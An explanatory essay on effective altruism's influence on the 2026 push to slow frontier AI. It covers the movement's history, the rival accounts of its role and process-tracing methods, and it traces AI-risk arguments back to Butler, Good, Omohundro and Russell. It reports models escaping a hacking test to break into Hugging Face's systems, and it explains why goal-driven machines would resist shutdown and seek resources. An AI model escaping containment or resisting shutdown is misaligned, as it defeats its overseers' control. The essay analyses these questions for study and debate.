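# Effective altruism's influence on the case for restricting frontier AI, and how to trace it

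## What effective altruism is and what is said of its influence

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that took shape between about 2009 and 2011. Its members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. Some give away a tenth of their income, and others choose careers by how much good they expect to do. Effective altruists have also funded, staffed and argued for much of the work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, which became a political issue in 2026. Trump administration officials alleged that EA was behind the public calls to slow down frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Admirers and opponents agree that the movement has influenced the debate, but they disagree about how much, in which direction, and whether its influence has been good for the public.

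### Origins and main bodies

In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started Giving What We Can with Ord's wife, the physician Bernadette Young. Its members, 23 at first and more than 11,500 by 2026, pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. According to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, the founders treated charity as a calculation of which causes save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar. The moral groundwork came from Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher who argued in 1972 that a stranger's distance makes no difference to our duty to help. In the United States, two former hedge fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had founded GiveWell in 2007 to compare charities by their results. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when Giving What We Can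 and a sister organisation held a vote on what to call their new umbrella body.

Four bodies matter most for the dispute over AI:

- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the umbrella body that came out of that vote, runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum, an online discussion site, and supports hundreds of local groups.
- 80,000 Hours, the sister organisation, researches which careers do the most good; its name is the number of hours in an average working life.
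- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and gives away mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype; about 86% of what it gave in 2025 went to AI.

EA has no leader or spokesperson, and the CEA, headed by Zachary Robinson, supports the movement without directing it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

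### Why part of the movement turned to AI

Effective altruists commonly compare causes by how much good it would do to solve the problem, how far extra money or labour would go towards solving it, and how little other people already spend on it. Malaria prevention and work against factory farming both do well on this test. Catastrophic risk enters the comparison once future people count for as much as present ones. If ten billion people could yet be born, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves ten thousand lives in expectation, and the figure grows in proportion as more generations are added. The whole estimate depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which is its weak point, because no trial can measure a change in the odds of extinction the way a field trial can measure the effect of bed nets.

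Many in the movement came to see AI as the most pressing of these risks. According to Forlini, they believe that advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless somebody finds a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. The problem was also neglected. MacAskill recalls in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that around 2014 people discussed the risk of an AI takeover but had few organisations or fellowships through which to work on it.

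The premise about future people is called longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. An effective altruist can reject it and still buy bed nets. Concern about AI doesn't require it either. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within the next few decades at 5% has reason enough to worry for the sake of people already alive. Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, notes that some people who work on global catastrophes justify the work this way.

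EA also differs from the rationalist community, the circle around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, though many people belong to both. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) traces that community to Overcoming Bias, a blog that started around 2006 or 2007, before Giving What We Can existed, but deliberately groups the two under one label, the "EA formation". The label is a reasonable description of who now associates with whom, but it is misleading about where the ideas came from, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues were writing about dangerous AI before there was an EA movement to fund them.

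Robinson's own case illustrates how the concern spread inside EA. For years a friend tried and failed to interest him in AI safety, which Robinson thought was "a delusion of privileged tech bros in the Bay Area". He later took a job at Open Philanthropy because he wanted a career helping others as much as he could, rather than to work on any one cause. He changed his mind about AI after many hours of talking with people who shared his principles but ranked the causes differently. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 42% of respondents said that they too had favoured a different cause when they joined. By 2023, 64% of the main-stage sessions on particular causes at EA Global dealt with existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential), compared with 21% on global health and development and 15% on animal welfare.

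Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* describes the same history as a trick that draws people in with talk of global poverty and then turns them toward AI doom. Robinson's story fits that reading poorly, since the general aim of helping others drew him in, not global poverty in particular. He did come to take AI safety seriously only after he got involved. But he describes long conversations with people who disagreed with him, and one would also expect him to change his mind that way if the arguments were good.

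Effective altruism sponsored the field of AI safety, but MacAskill writes that the field now has its own institutions and momentum, and that its student groups often displace EA groups on university campuses.

### The FTX collapse

Until late 2022 the public face of EA was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation funded EA organisations. FTX went bankrupt that November, the foundation closed, and a court later convicted him of fraud. The movement had grown steadily until then but went through several hard years afterwards, though Robinson told eNCA that "we're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at a New York conference in October 2026.

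Besides money, EA lost some of its willingness to speak under its own name. MacAskill complains of a "PR mentality" after FTX, in which people at the core of the movement asked what was good for the brand before they asked what was true. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile account, says that many effective altruists gave up the label but the ideas endured. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an insider's post on the EA Forum, makes a similar point about people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Anyone trying to measure the movement's influence will therefore encounter people who have real ties to it but no longer mention it when they describe themselves.

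### The events of 2026

The quarrel over EA grew out of events between July and September 2026. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped the test environment during an internal test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, by Fortune's count (*'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).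 On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of pacing development, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). From 14 September President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, took this as a sign that the administration had found a new villain.

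A commenter on the EA Forum thread *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* found that the Wikipedia article on effective altruism had far fewer page views than during the FTX collapse, though the attack may have felt to effective altruists like the worst moment in the movement's history. Another commenter reasonably replied that the people the administration was stirring up were unlikely to be reading Wikipedia.

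### Four accounts of the movement's influence

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as Trump's "AI czar" and adviser, holds that effective altruists manufactured the alarm. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he was already blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that billionaires close to EA had paid for, and he cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who maps the organisations that warn of AI doom. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, similarly reads Coxon's resignation as the work of a network practised in handling the press, though he grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. A campaign can be both organised and sincere, so Sacks and Goertzel need to show that the alarm would have been much smaller without the money and the planning.

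Admirers of effective altruism (EA) make nearly the same causal claim as its critics, but they count it in the movement's favor. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference, told eNCA that without EA's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". He found the interest in AI off-putting at first and now thinks he was "totally wrong". On this view, effective altruists deserve credit for noticing a real danger while it was still unfashionable. Brandes and Sacks both assume that the concern depended on EA, but they disagree about whether the danger is real. Both are wrong about the movement's importance if the concern would have arisen anyway.

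A good deal of evidence suggests that it might have. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called in September for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence; Fortune reported both in its story on Coxon. Data centres had also become unpopular for separate reasons. The Hugging Face break-in shook even Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, who said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Effective altruists are among many people raising such concerns. A *Politico* poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows how far the fear had spread by September,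 not where people got it. Türk and Sanders may also have picked up arguments that effective altruists had paid others to develop.

People who want AI development stopped or held back make a very different complaint, that EA has shielded the companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its stock market flotation to bring the movement billions of dollars. EA does have ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Scribner notes, however, that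 neither she nor her brother Dario has identified as an effective altruist. Nor does a grant or a marriage by itself show that anyone treated a company leniently. Some people within the movement have also disputed the charge. When a campaigner for a pause left the EA Forum with a post called *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, and described members as being on the AI industry's "money and glory payroll", one reader answered that he had given $30,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, and another cited a survey in which only 5% of the Forum's users wanted to accelerate AI.

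Sacks and Williams could both be partly right. Effective altruism has no leader, so some members can fund warnings about AI through grants while others take jobs at AI companies and give those companies a reputation for care.

Robinson replies that the critics have mistaken a part of EA for the whole. "I think it would be false to say EA is AI safety," he told eNCA, adding that global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, goes further and says that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Robinson had already made his argument in 2024, before the attacks, but he also acknowledged then that AI safety got more attention than any other single cause in the CEA's own programmes, and he expected this to continue. His argument rebuts the claim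 that EA is a single-issue campaign, but it does much less to settle how strongly effective altruists have shaped the debate on AI, since a movement can spend most of its money on malaria and still be the chief funder of a field as small as AI safety was.

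## How to turn the accusation into claims that can be tested

In September 2026 a memo circulated in the White House in which one of Trump's political advisers wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). The phrase could mean that effective altruists came up with the arguments that AI is dangerous, that they paid people to repeat them, or that they planned the summer's warnings together. Good evidence for one of these claims can easily seem to prove all three.

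### Eight claims in one

"EA is behind it" contains at least eight claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim: effective altruists... | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| originated the arguments | The earliest statement of an argument comes from someone already in the movement | Somebody outside the movement published the same argument earlier |
| spread them | Outsiders cite EA-linked work, or reuse its unusual wording and examples | Outsiders name other sources, or made the argument before that work appeared |
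| paid for them | Grant records and tax filings that give recipient, sum and purpose | Full accounts with no such money in them |
| placed people | A grantmaker or fellowship paid for the post or arranged it | The person got the post by ordinary hiring, with no EA money |
| drafted laws | Drafts or emails with wording that later turns up in the bill | A drafting history that traces the wording to someone else |
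| coordinated campaigns | A plan, older than the events, for who speaks and when | Messages in which the participants are surprised by one another's actions |
| hid their part | Instructions to keep quiet, or silence where the rules require disclosure | Public disclosure at the time |
| caused the outcome | The outcome is much weaker where EA money and people are absent | The same outcome appears just as strongly without them |

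Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A foundation can fund a research group without telling it what to write, and a group can draft a clause of a bill openly. Effective altruists might also have invented an argument that persuaded hardly anyone until a frightening incident changed people's minds. Yudkowsky's writing about AI before the movement existed counts against the claim that effective altruists originated the arguments, but it doesn't show who funded what later.

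The last claim is the hardest to establish, and a critic who makes it has to say which outcome EA caused. Public fear in the polls, the company chiefs' support for a slowdown and Senator Sanders's promised bill may have different causes. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, also asks for evidence of the steps between cause and outcome. In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, he writes that if an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by setting off forest fires across the globe, there should be soot in sediment of that age all over the world. Likewise, if a grant caused a senator's bill, there should be a report that the grant paid for, a meeting or message through which the senator's staff received it, and some of the report's reasoning in the bill.

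The charge of concealment is easy to state in a way that no evidence could count against. If a critic treats one official's open membership of EA as proof of the movement's reach, and another official's denial as proof that the movement hides its reach, every answer confirms the theory. Van Evera compares such theories to the belief that good fortune is God's reward, disaster God's punishment and cruelty a test of faith. A critic can avoid the problem by saying in advance what evidence would show that an official has no connection to EA.

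### Who counts as an effective altruist

Giving What We Can has a list of members, but the effective altruism movement as a whole does not, so anyone who makes one of the eight claims has to decide whose actions count as EA's. Each of the five common ways to decide gets some cases wrong.

Letting people say whether they are effective altruists respects their own account of what they believe, but it misses those who dropped the label after FTX collapsed. For example, Forlini reports that 70% of members lean left and that their average age is 32.4. These figures come from a 2024 survey on the EA Forum, which people who had drifted away were less likely to answer.

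Grants are documented, but a scientist may take a grantmaker's money for one project without caring about its philosophy. Employment shows a closer tie than a single grant, but counting only employees leaves out donors and volunteers. An EA Forum account shows very little, because anyone can open one and some people do so to attack EA. For example, the campaigner who accused the Forum's members of being on the AI industry's payroll had an account there.

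Social ties are the broadest criterion for linking someone to EA. AI safety is a small field in which people marry each other, share houses and change employers, and people in the same social circles often disagree. An Anthropic employee pointed out on the Forum that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with EA. If sharing a house is enough to make someone part of the movement, then both Anthropic and its critics have ties to EA.

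Whether Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts as part of the movement depends on the criterion chosen. The memo lists him among the people who "built the [EA] network". By self-description he is outside it, since he has insisted in interviews that he is not a member, as Curi and Caputo note.

Amodei's record of giving shows that he was involved in effective altruism early. In *My donation for 2009*, a guest post published by GiveWell (June 2010), he introduces himself as a physics student at Princeton and explains how he chose a charity, a decision he had discussed at length with GiveWell's staff. According to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a post on the EA Forum, he was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. The memoir *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* also credits him with pointing its author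 to GiveWell, where the author went on to work.

It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy employed Amodei, because not everyone would count an advisory role as a job. According to the Forum post, he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy while he was sharing a house with Karnofsky and with Paul Christiano, another of its advisers.

Checking for grants yields weaker evidence than critics suppose. The post names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as early investors in Anthropic but mentions no grant to Amodei, and an investor, unlike a grantmaker, expects a return. *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (spiked, 2026) ignores this difference. It attributes most of Anthropic's early funding to effective altruists and calls it "tempting to think of the company as an EA vehicle". It even lists Daniela Amodei's old job at the payments company Stripe as a tie, because Stripe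 supports "Progress Studies", which is a different project from EA.

The Forum post, though thorough, also doesn't mention a Forum account in Amodei's name. But he clearly has social ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky was his housemate and is now his brother-in-law, and in December 2012 GiveWell (2012) compiled notes of a conversation with Amodei, Christiano and six others.

None of these ties makes Amodei a founder, since other people started Giving What We Can and GiveWell. On this evidence, he was an early supporter who has lasting ties to the movement through friends and family but does not use its name. The memo therefore overstates his role, but saying he has nothing to do with EA would be just as misleading.

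Evidence about how people describe themselves should also be dated. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", which she thought a bit outdated. A commenter on the Forum post responded by quoting her 2017 wedding page, which described her and Karnofsky as "both excited about effective altruism". Both statements could have been true when she made them, though the wedding page makes her 2025 answer look less than forthcoming. The Anthropic employee gave a reasonably balanced description, calling the company far more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large firm but far less so than an actual EA organisation.

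The most useful criterion depends on the claim. Grants matter most if the claim is that EA paid for something, and messages between people matter most if the claim is that they coordinated. A fair investigator chooses the criterion before looking at names and applies it to opponents of regulation too.

### Which came first, the worry or the tie

Even a well-documented tie to EA doesn't show that a person got their opinions from it, because the opinions may have led to the tie. People who already worry about AI look for work on the problem, and effective altruists offer many of the jobs and grants.

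Suppose 200 researchers come to fear AI through their own work. Sixty of them look for full-time jobs on the problem, and fifty of those end up in posts that EA-linked funders pay for. A journalist who studies these sixty professionals will find that five in six have EA ties, although EA persuaded none of them to fear AI.

This kind of selection also affects the companies. Forlini writes that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do great good or great harm. Their presence is partly a result of concern about AI, so it can't by itself show where the concern came from. A third factor can produce the same pattern. Someone who read Yudkowsky's blog in 2008 might have become both afraid of AI and inclined to join an EA group a few years later, even if the group did nothing to cause the fear.

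Dates help to separate these possibilities. Zachary Robinson changed his mind about AI after he joined Open Philanthropy. Amodei's guest post shows that he was close to GiveWell by 2010, but it is about a charitable donation and doesn't show where his views on AI came from. Rejected grant applicants would make a useful comparison group, because if they kept warning about AI at their own expense, grant money was not the source of their opinion.

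Reverse causation weakens the claim that EA persuaded people to worry about AI, but it barely affects the claim that EA money helped worried people reach a larger audience. Someone who was already worried will reach more readers if they are paid to write about AI all week than if they write only at weekends.

### Four kinds of test

Political scientists have a method for questions like these, which they call process tracing. They take a single case, set out the rival explanations, and look for the traces that each would have left behind. Van Evera sorts the tests by two properties of a prediction. A prediction is certain if the explanation can't be true without it, and unique if no other explanation makes it. Andrew Bennett of Georgetown University later restated the scheme in terms of whether passing a test is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation, and Collier (2011), in *Understanding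 Process Tracing*, adapted Bennett's version for teaching. There are four combinations:

- A straw in the wind is neither certain nor unique. A campaigner for an AI pause once attended an EA Global conference. That is slightly more likely if EA recruited the campaigner than if it didn't, but plenty of people go to conferences out of curiosity.
- A hoop test is certain but not unique. Suppose the claim is that a grant led a think tank to call for the licensing of frontier AI. The think tank must have known of the money before it made the call. If it didn't, the claim fails. If it did, the claim survives, but so do many others, since a great deal else also happened before the call.
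- A smoking gun is unique but not certain. An advocacy group's draft, dated a month before a senator introduced an AI bill, contains the same odd definition as the bill and the same mistake in a cross-reference. It is hard to explain that unless the text passed from one to the other. Failure to find such a draft means little, because most drafts stay private.
- A doubly decisive test is both certain and unique. Van Evera's example is a bank's security camera that records the robbers' faces. The nearest thing in AI policy would be a complete drafting file, with the author and date of every change to a bill. It would settle whether the group wrote the clause, but investigators rarely get one.

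The same clue can belong under different headings, depending on what the investigator knows. Collier illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse's trainer is found dead, having carried a surgical knife. If such a knife is extraordinary for a man in his position, it is a smoking gun that proves he meant to harm the horse. If it is merely unusual, it is a straw in the wind. The weight of shared wording in AI bills also depends on how unusual the wording is. Two documents probably share an author if they contain the same peculiar threshold and the same typing error, but not merely because both use the stock phrase "frontier model".

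Weak clues can add up to a strong case when stronger tests rule out the alternatives. Holmes rules out two suspects with hoop tests, and several straws in the wind then point to the horse, which had kicked its trainer. The method works only if the list of suspects is complete. In AI policy, more than one explanation can also be true, because EA money and real public alarm may both have helped bring about the same bill.

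### How much a clue is worth

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue that the four categories are unnecessary, because evidence varies by degree. They ask how probable a clue would be if one hypothesis were true, how probable it would be if a rival were true, and divide the first number by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. It tells us how far to shift our opinion, by a rule that follows from Bayes' theorem:

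odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose we want to test the claim that several groups coordinated a campaign for limits on AI. Before looking at the evidence, we give it a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (all numbers here are illustrative). We then learn that the groups share a funder. That is very likely if they coordinated, say 0.9, but also likely if they didn't, say 0.7, because a few grantmakers support much of this small field. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. Multiplying the original odds of 0.25 by 1.29 gives new odds of about 0.32, which is a probability of 0.32 ÷ 1.32, or about 24%.

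Suppose instead that someone finds a joint plan, dated before the campaign, that assigns each group its part. Groups that coordinate often leave no such document where others can find it, so the probability of finding one if they did coordinate might be only 0.3. If they didn't, the probability would be much lower, say 0.01, because the document would have to be a forgery or a plan that nobody carried out. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30, which raises the odds of coordination from 0.25 to 7.5 and the probability from 20% to about 88%.

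| Finding | Probability if coordinated | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of coordination, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared funder | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 24% |
| No shared funder | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 8% |
| Dated joint plan | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 88% |
| No joint plan found | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 15% |

If the groups coordinated, we would be more likely to find a shared funder than a joint plan. But a shared funder is much weaker evidence of coordination, because the groups would be nearly as likely to have one if they hadn't coordinated. Finding no shared funder would be more informative than finding one. Finding a joint plan would greatly strengthen the case for coordination, while failing to find one would weaken it only a little.

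How strongly a clue supports coordination depends on the alternative explanation. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is weak evidence against A if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the other suspect is a stranger. Similarly, a shared funder is weak evidence of coordination if the alternative is that one grantmaker backed several groups because they already agreed with it. If the alternative is that strangers spoke up independently after an alarming incident, the probability of a shared funder without coordination might be 0.2 instead of 0.7, and finding one would raise the probability of coordination from 20% to 53%. Critics and defenders of EA can therefore agree about every grant and still disagree about what the grants show, because they are comparing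 coordination with different alternatives. Where the explanations can be true together, Fairfield and Charman suggest dividing them by degree, which here would mean separate hypotheses for a campaign that was mostly planned, mostly spontaneous, or an even mixture.

They also recommend treating testimony as the fact that a particular person made a statement, and leaving open whether the statement is true. A political adviser who wants to discredit EA would write that it "built the AI-doom pipeline" whether or not it had, so the memo is very weak evidence that it did. Anthropic has reasons to distance itself from an unpopular movement, so its staff's denials deserve about the same weight.

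Treating clues as independent when they depend on one another overstates the evidence. About fourteen independent clues, each as weak as the shared funder, would together be as strong as the evidence of the joint plan. But groups that share a funder are likely to also share advisers, conferences and former employees, so these ties add less evidence once we know about the funder. Similarly, ten articles that take their list of grants from the same database count as roughly one piece of evidence.

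The numbers are the weakest part of the method. If a joint plan had a probability of 0.05 without coordination instead of 0.01, finding one would raise the probability of coordination to 60%, not 88%. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who begins at 5% would reach only 61% after seeing the plan, and someone who begins at 50% would reach 97%. By Fairfield and Charman's rough standard, decisive evidence favours one hypothesis over another by about a thousand to one, so a ratio of 30 falls well short. They concede that any figures for evidence of this kind are partly arbitrary and suggest, among other things, publishing the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own starting odds. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book on the subject, reports a colleague's defence that researchers have to make these judgements anyway and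 the arithmetic makes them explicit. Two people who disagree about EA can then find out whether they differ over the starting odds, over how common shared funders are in the field, or over whether the joint plan is genuine.

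## How to find where an argument was first made

The claim that effective altruists originated the arguments against rapid AI development is easier to test than the other seven claims, because publications are dated. The main difficulty is deciding whether a text from before 2009 contains the same argument or only covers the same subject.

### The procedure

Start by writing out the argument as premises and a conclusion. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI employees' letter of July, is short enough to show how:

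1. AI companies could be close to automating AI research.
2. Automated research might speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.
3. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.
4. Nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier.
5. The US government should therefore support an international effort to develop those tools.

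Each premise then needs its own search, because premises differ in age. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had published a version of premise 2 by 1965, but tracing the letter to him explains only one of its four premises. Premise 3 is familiar from Cold War debates about arms races. Premise 1 describes the state of the industry in 2026, so the employees can't have taken it from an old book.

Writing the premises down also shows where people disagree about what needs a source. Amodei has called the idea that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal a "hidden assumption". A critic quoted in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a post on LessWrong, replies that it is "actually a carefully argued conclusion". If the critic is right, tracing the reasoning behind the idea matters more than finding who first asserted it.

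Following citations backwards works better than searching for modern terms, because older authors used other words. A search for "superintelligence" will miss Good, who wrote about "ultraintelligent" machines. Dates need checking against the original printing. The blog Rough Type dates Samuel Butler's essay *Darwin Among the Machines* to 1865, but the reprint carries the original dateline of 13 June 1863. Even a careful search shows only that an argument is at least as old as the earliest text found, since somebody may have made it earlier in a letter or a forgotten magazine.

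Anyone tracing an argument also has to distinguish it from the phrase people use for it and the policy they draw from it. Someone can adopt the word "pacing" without the reasons behind it, or accept the reasons and propose more money for safety research instead of limits on development.

The last step is to ask whether later authors borrowed the argument or reached it independently. The best evidence of borrowing is a citation or an acknowledgement, followed by the reuse of an unusual example. Borrowing requires access to the earlier text, but access doesn't show that someone read it. Authors are more likely to have reached an argument independently when its premises are common.

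A common error is to stop at the first famous source. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI firms, opens with Amodei advocating "pacing the frontier" in September and then mentions the employees' letter. Amodei took the phrase from that letter, which predates his essay by six weeks, but a reader could easily conclude that he invented it.

The other error is to match topics instead of claims. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, but the film contains no argument that machines with quite different goals would also resist shutdown.

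### Machines may escape human control

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he applied Darwin's theory to machines. He argued that people breed better machines each generation and spend more and more of their lives tending them, so machines will eventually hold the real power. He expected them to treat us kindly, as we treat our domestic animals, because they would need us for maintenance. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and said that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

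Butler was not quite the only writer to have this idea, which was apparently not hard to come up with once Darwin's book was out. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, the American botanist Asa Gray published what may be the first analogy between biological and technological evolution in 1860. Over the next twenty years, at least three authors wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve, and about what they might mean for humanity.

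Alan Turing reached a similar conclusion in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, we should have "to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. This reference shows that Turing took the conclusion from Butler, though his reasons were his own.

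The mathematician Norbert Wiener added another reason in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene before the damage is done, so they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Butler's machines escape control because people depend on them, while Wiener's could cause a disaster by following their instructions exactly. Today's worries about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal are much closer to Wiener's.

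Good supplied the premise about self-improvement. In a 1965 paper, he argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The paper is the famous source, but Good had already described the explosion in a 1959 lecture. He had also worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, so their conversations may have influenced him.

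The argument that machines may escape control is therefore older than EA, by 44 years counting from Good's paper or 146 counting from Butler's letter. Effective altruists inherited it, partly through Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both cite Good.

### Almost any goal gives a machine reason to resist shutdown

A more specific argument is that a machine might resist control even if nobody built it to be hostile. Having more resources and staying switched on usually help a machine achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so a sufficiently capable machine will tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. In another 1951 lecture, Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" to keep machines subservient, but he did not argue that a machine would have reason to prevent this. He discussed the same topic, but that does not make him the source of the argument.

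Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the argument its standard form in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He used the example of a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while it is off, and extra computing power would help it play better, so without special precautions it would resist being turned off and try to break into other machines. Omohundro derived several such drives by assuming that the machine acts rationally to maximise some measure of success.

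Parts of the argument are older. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky described a machine that is asked to solve a famous mathematics problem and converts the solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone in the process. A widely used AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits a similar example to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, but says only that he "once suggested" it. In 2003 Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. These examples illustrate the premise about resources. Omohundro added a systematic argument that very different goals lead to the same behaviour.

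The argument's later history is well documented. Bostrom cited Omohundro in a 2012 paper that named it the "instrumental convergence thesis", and brought it to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). Omohundro had thanked Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel for discussing the ideas with him. In 2026, Goertzel attributed Jacob Coxon's resignation to a network of effective altruists. The people who discussed machine motives in 2008 knew one another, and some later became opponents.

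Russell, a professor at Berkeley, often puts the point as a joke: a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. His version adds a condition, that the machine is certain of its objective. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), he and three colleagues considered a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Let *u* be the value of the action to the person, who knows it, while the robot has only an estimate. Switching off is worth 0, and the other two options are worth:

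acting at once = E[*u*]

letting the person decide = E[max(*u*, 0)]

E stands for the expected value. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that *u* is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will stop the action if it is harmful, so the robot does better by leaving its off switch alone. If it were certain that *u* was +10, both options would be worth 10, and any chance of the person pressing the switch by mistake would give the robot a reason to disable it.

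Russell's result limits Omohundro's argument without refuting it, because the result holds only if the robot is unsure of its goal and the person chooses well. The result also shows why the claim "AI will resist shutdown" is too vague to trace. Omohundro and Russell agree about machines with fixed goals, but Russell thinks engineers should build a different kind of machine.

Omohundro's paper appeared a year before Giving What We Can, so EA did not originate this argument. It did come from overlapping circles, since some of the people who developed it, especially Yudkowsky and Bostrom, later strongly influenced EA. Russell is a harder case for critics because he had a long career in AI before the movement existed, and his textbook discussed Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's work by 2009, years before Open Philanthropy funded his research centre.

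### Dangerous technologies should come later than protective ones

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued that people probably can't stop a feasible technology for good, but they can affect how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He concluded that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying the means of biological warfare. He introduced "differential technological development" as his own name for this policy.

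Some of the reasoning was older than the name. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Bostrom cites, had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that responsible countries needed to develop defences against self-copying nanomachines before they became a threat. Bostrom turned this concern about one technology into a general rule.

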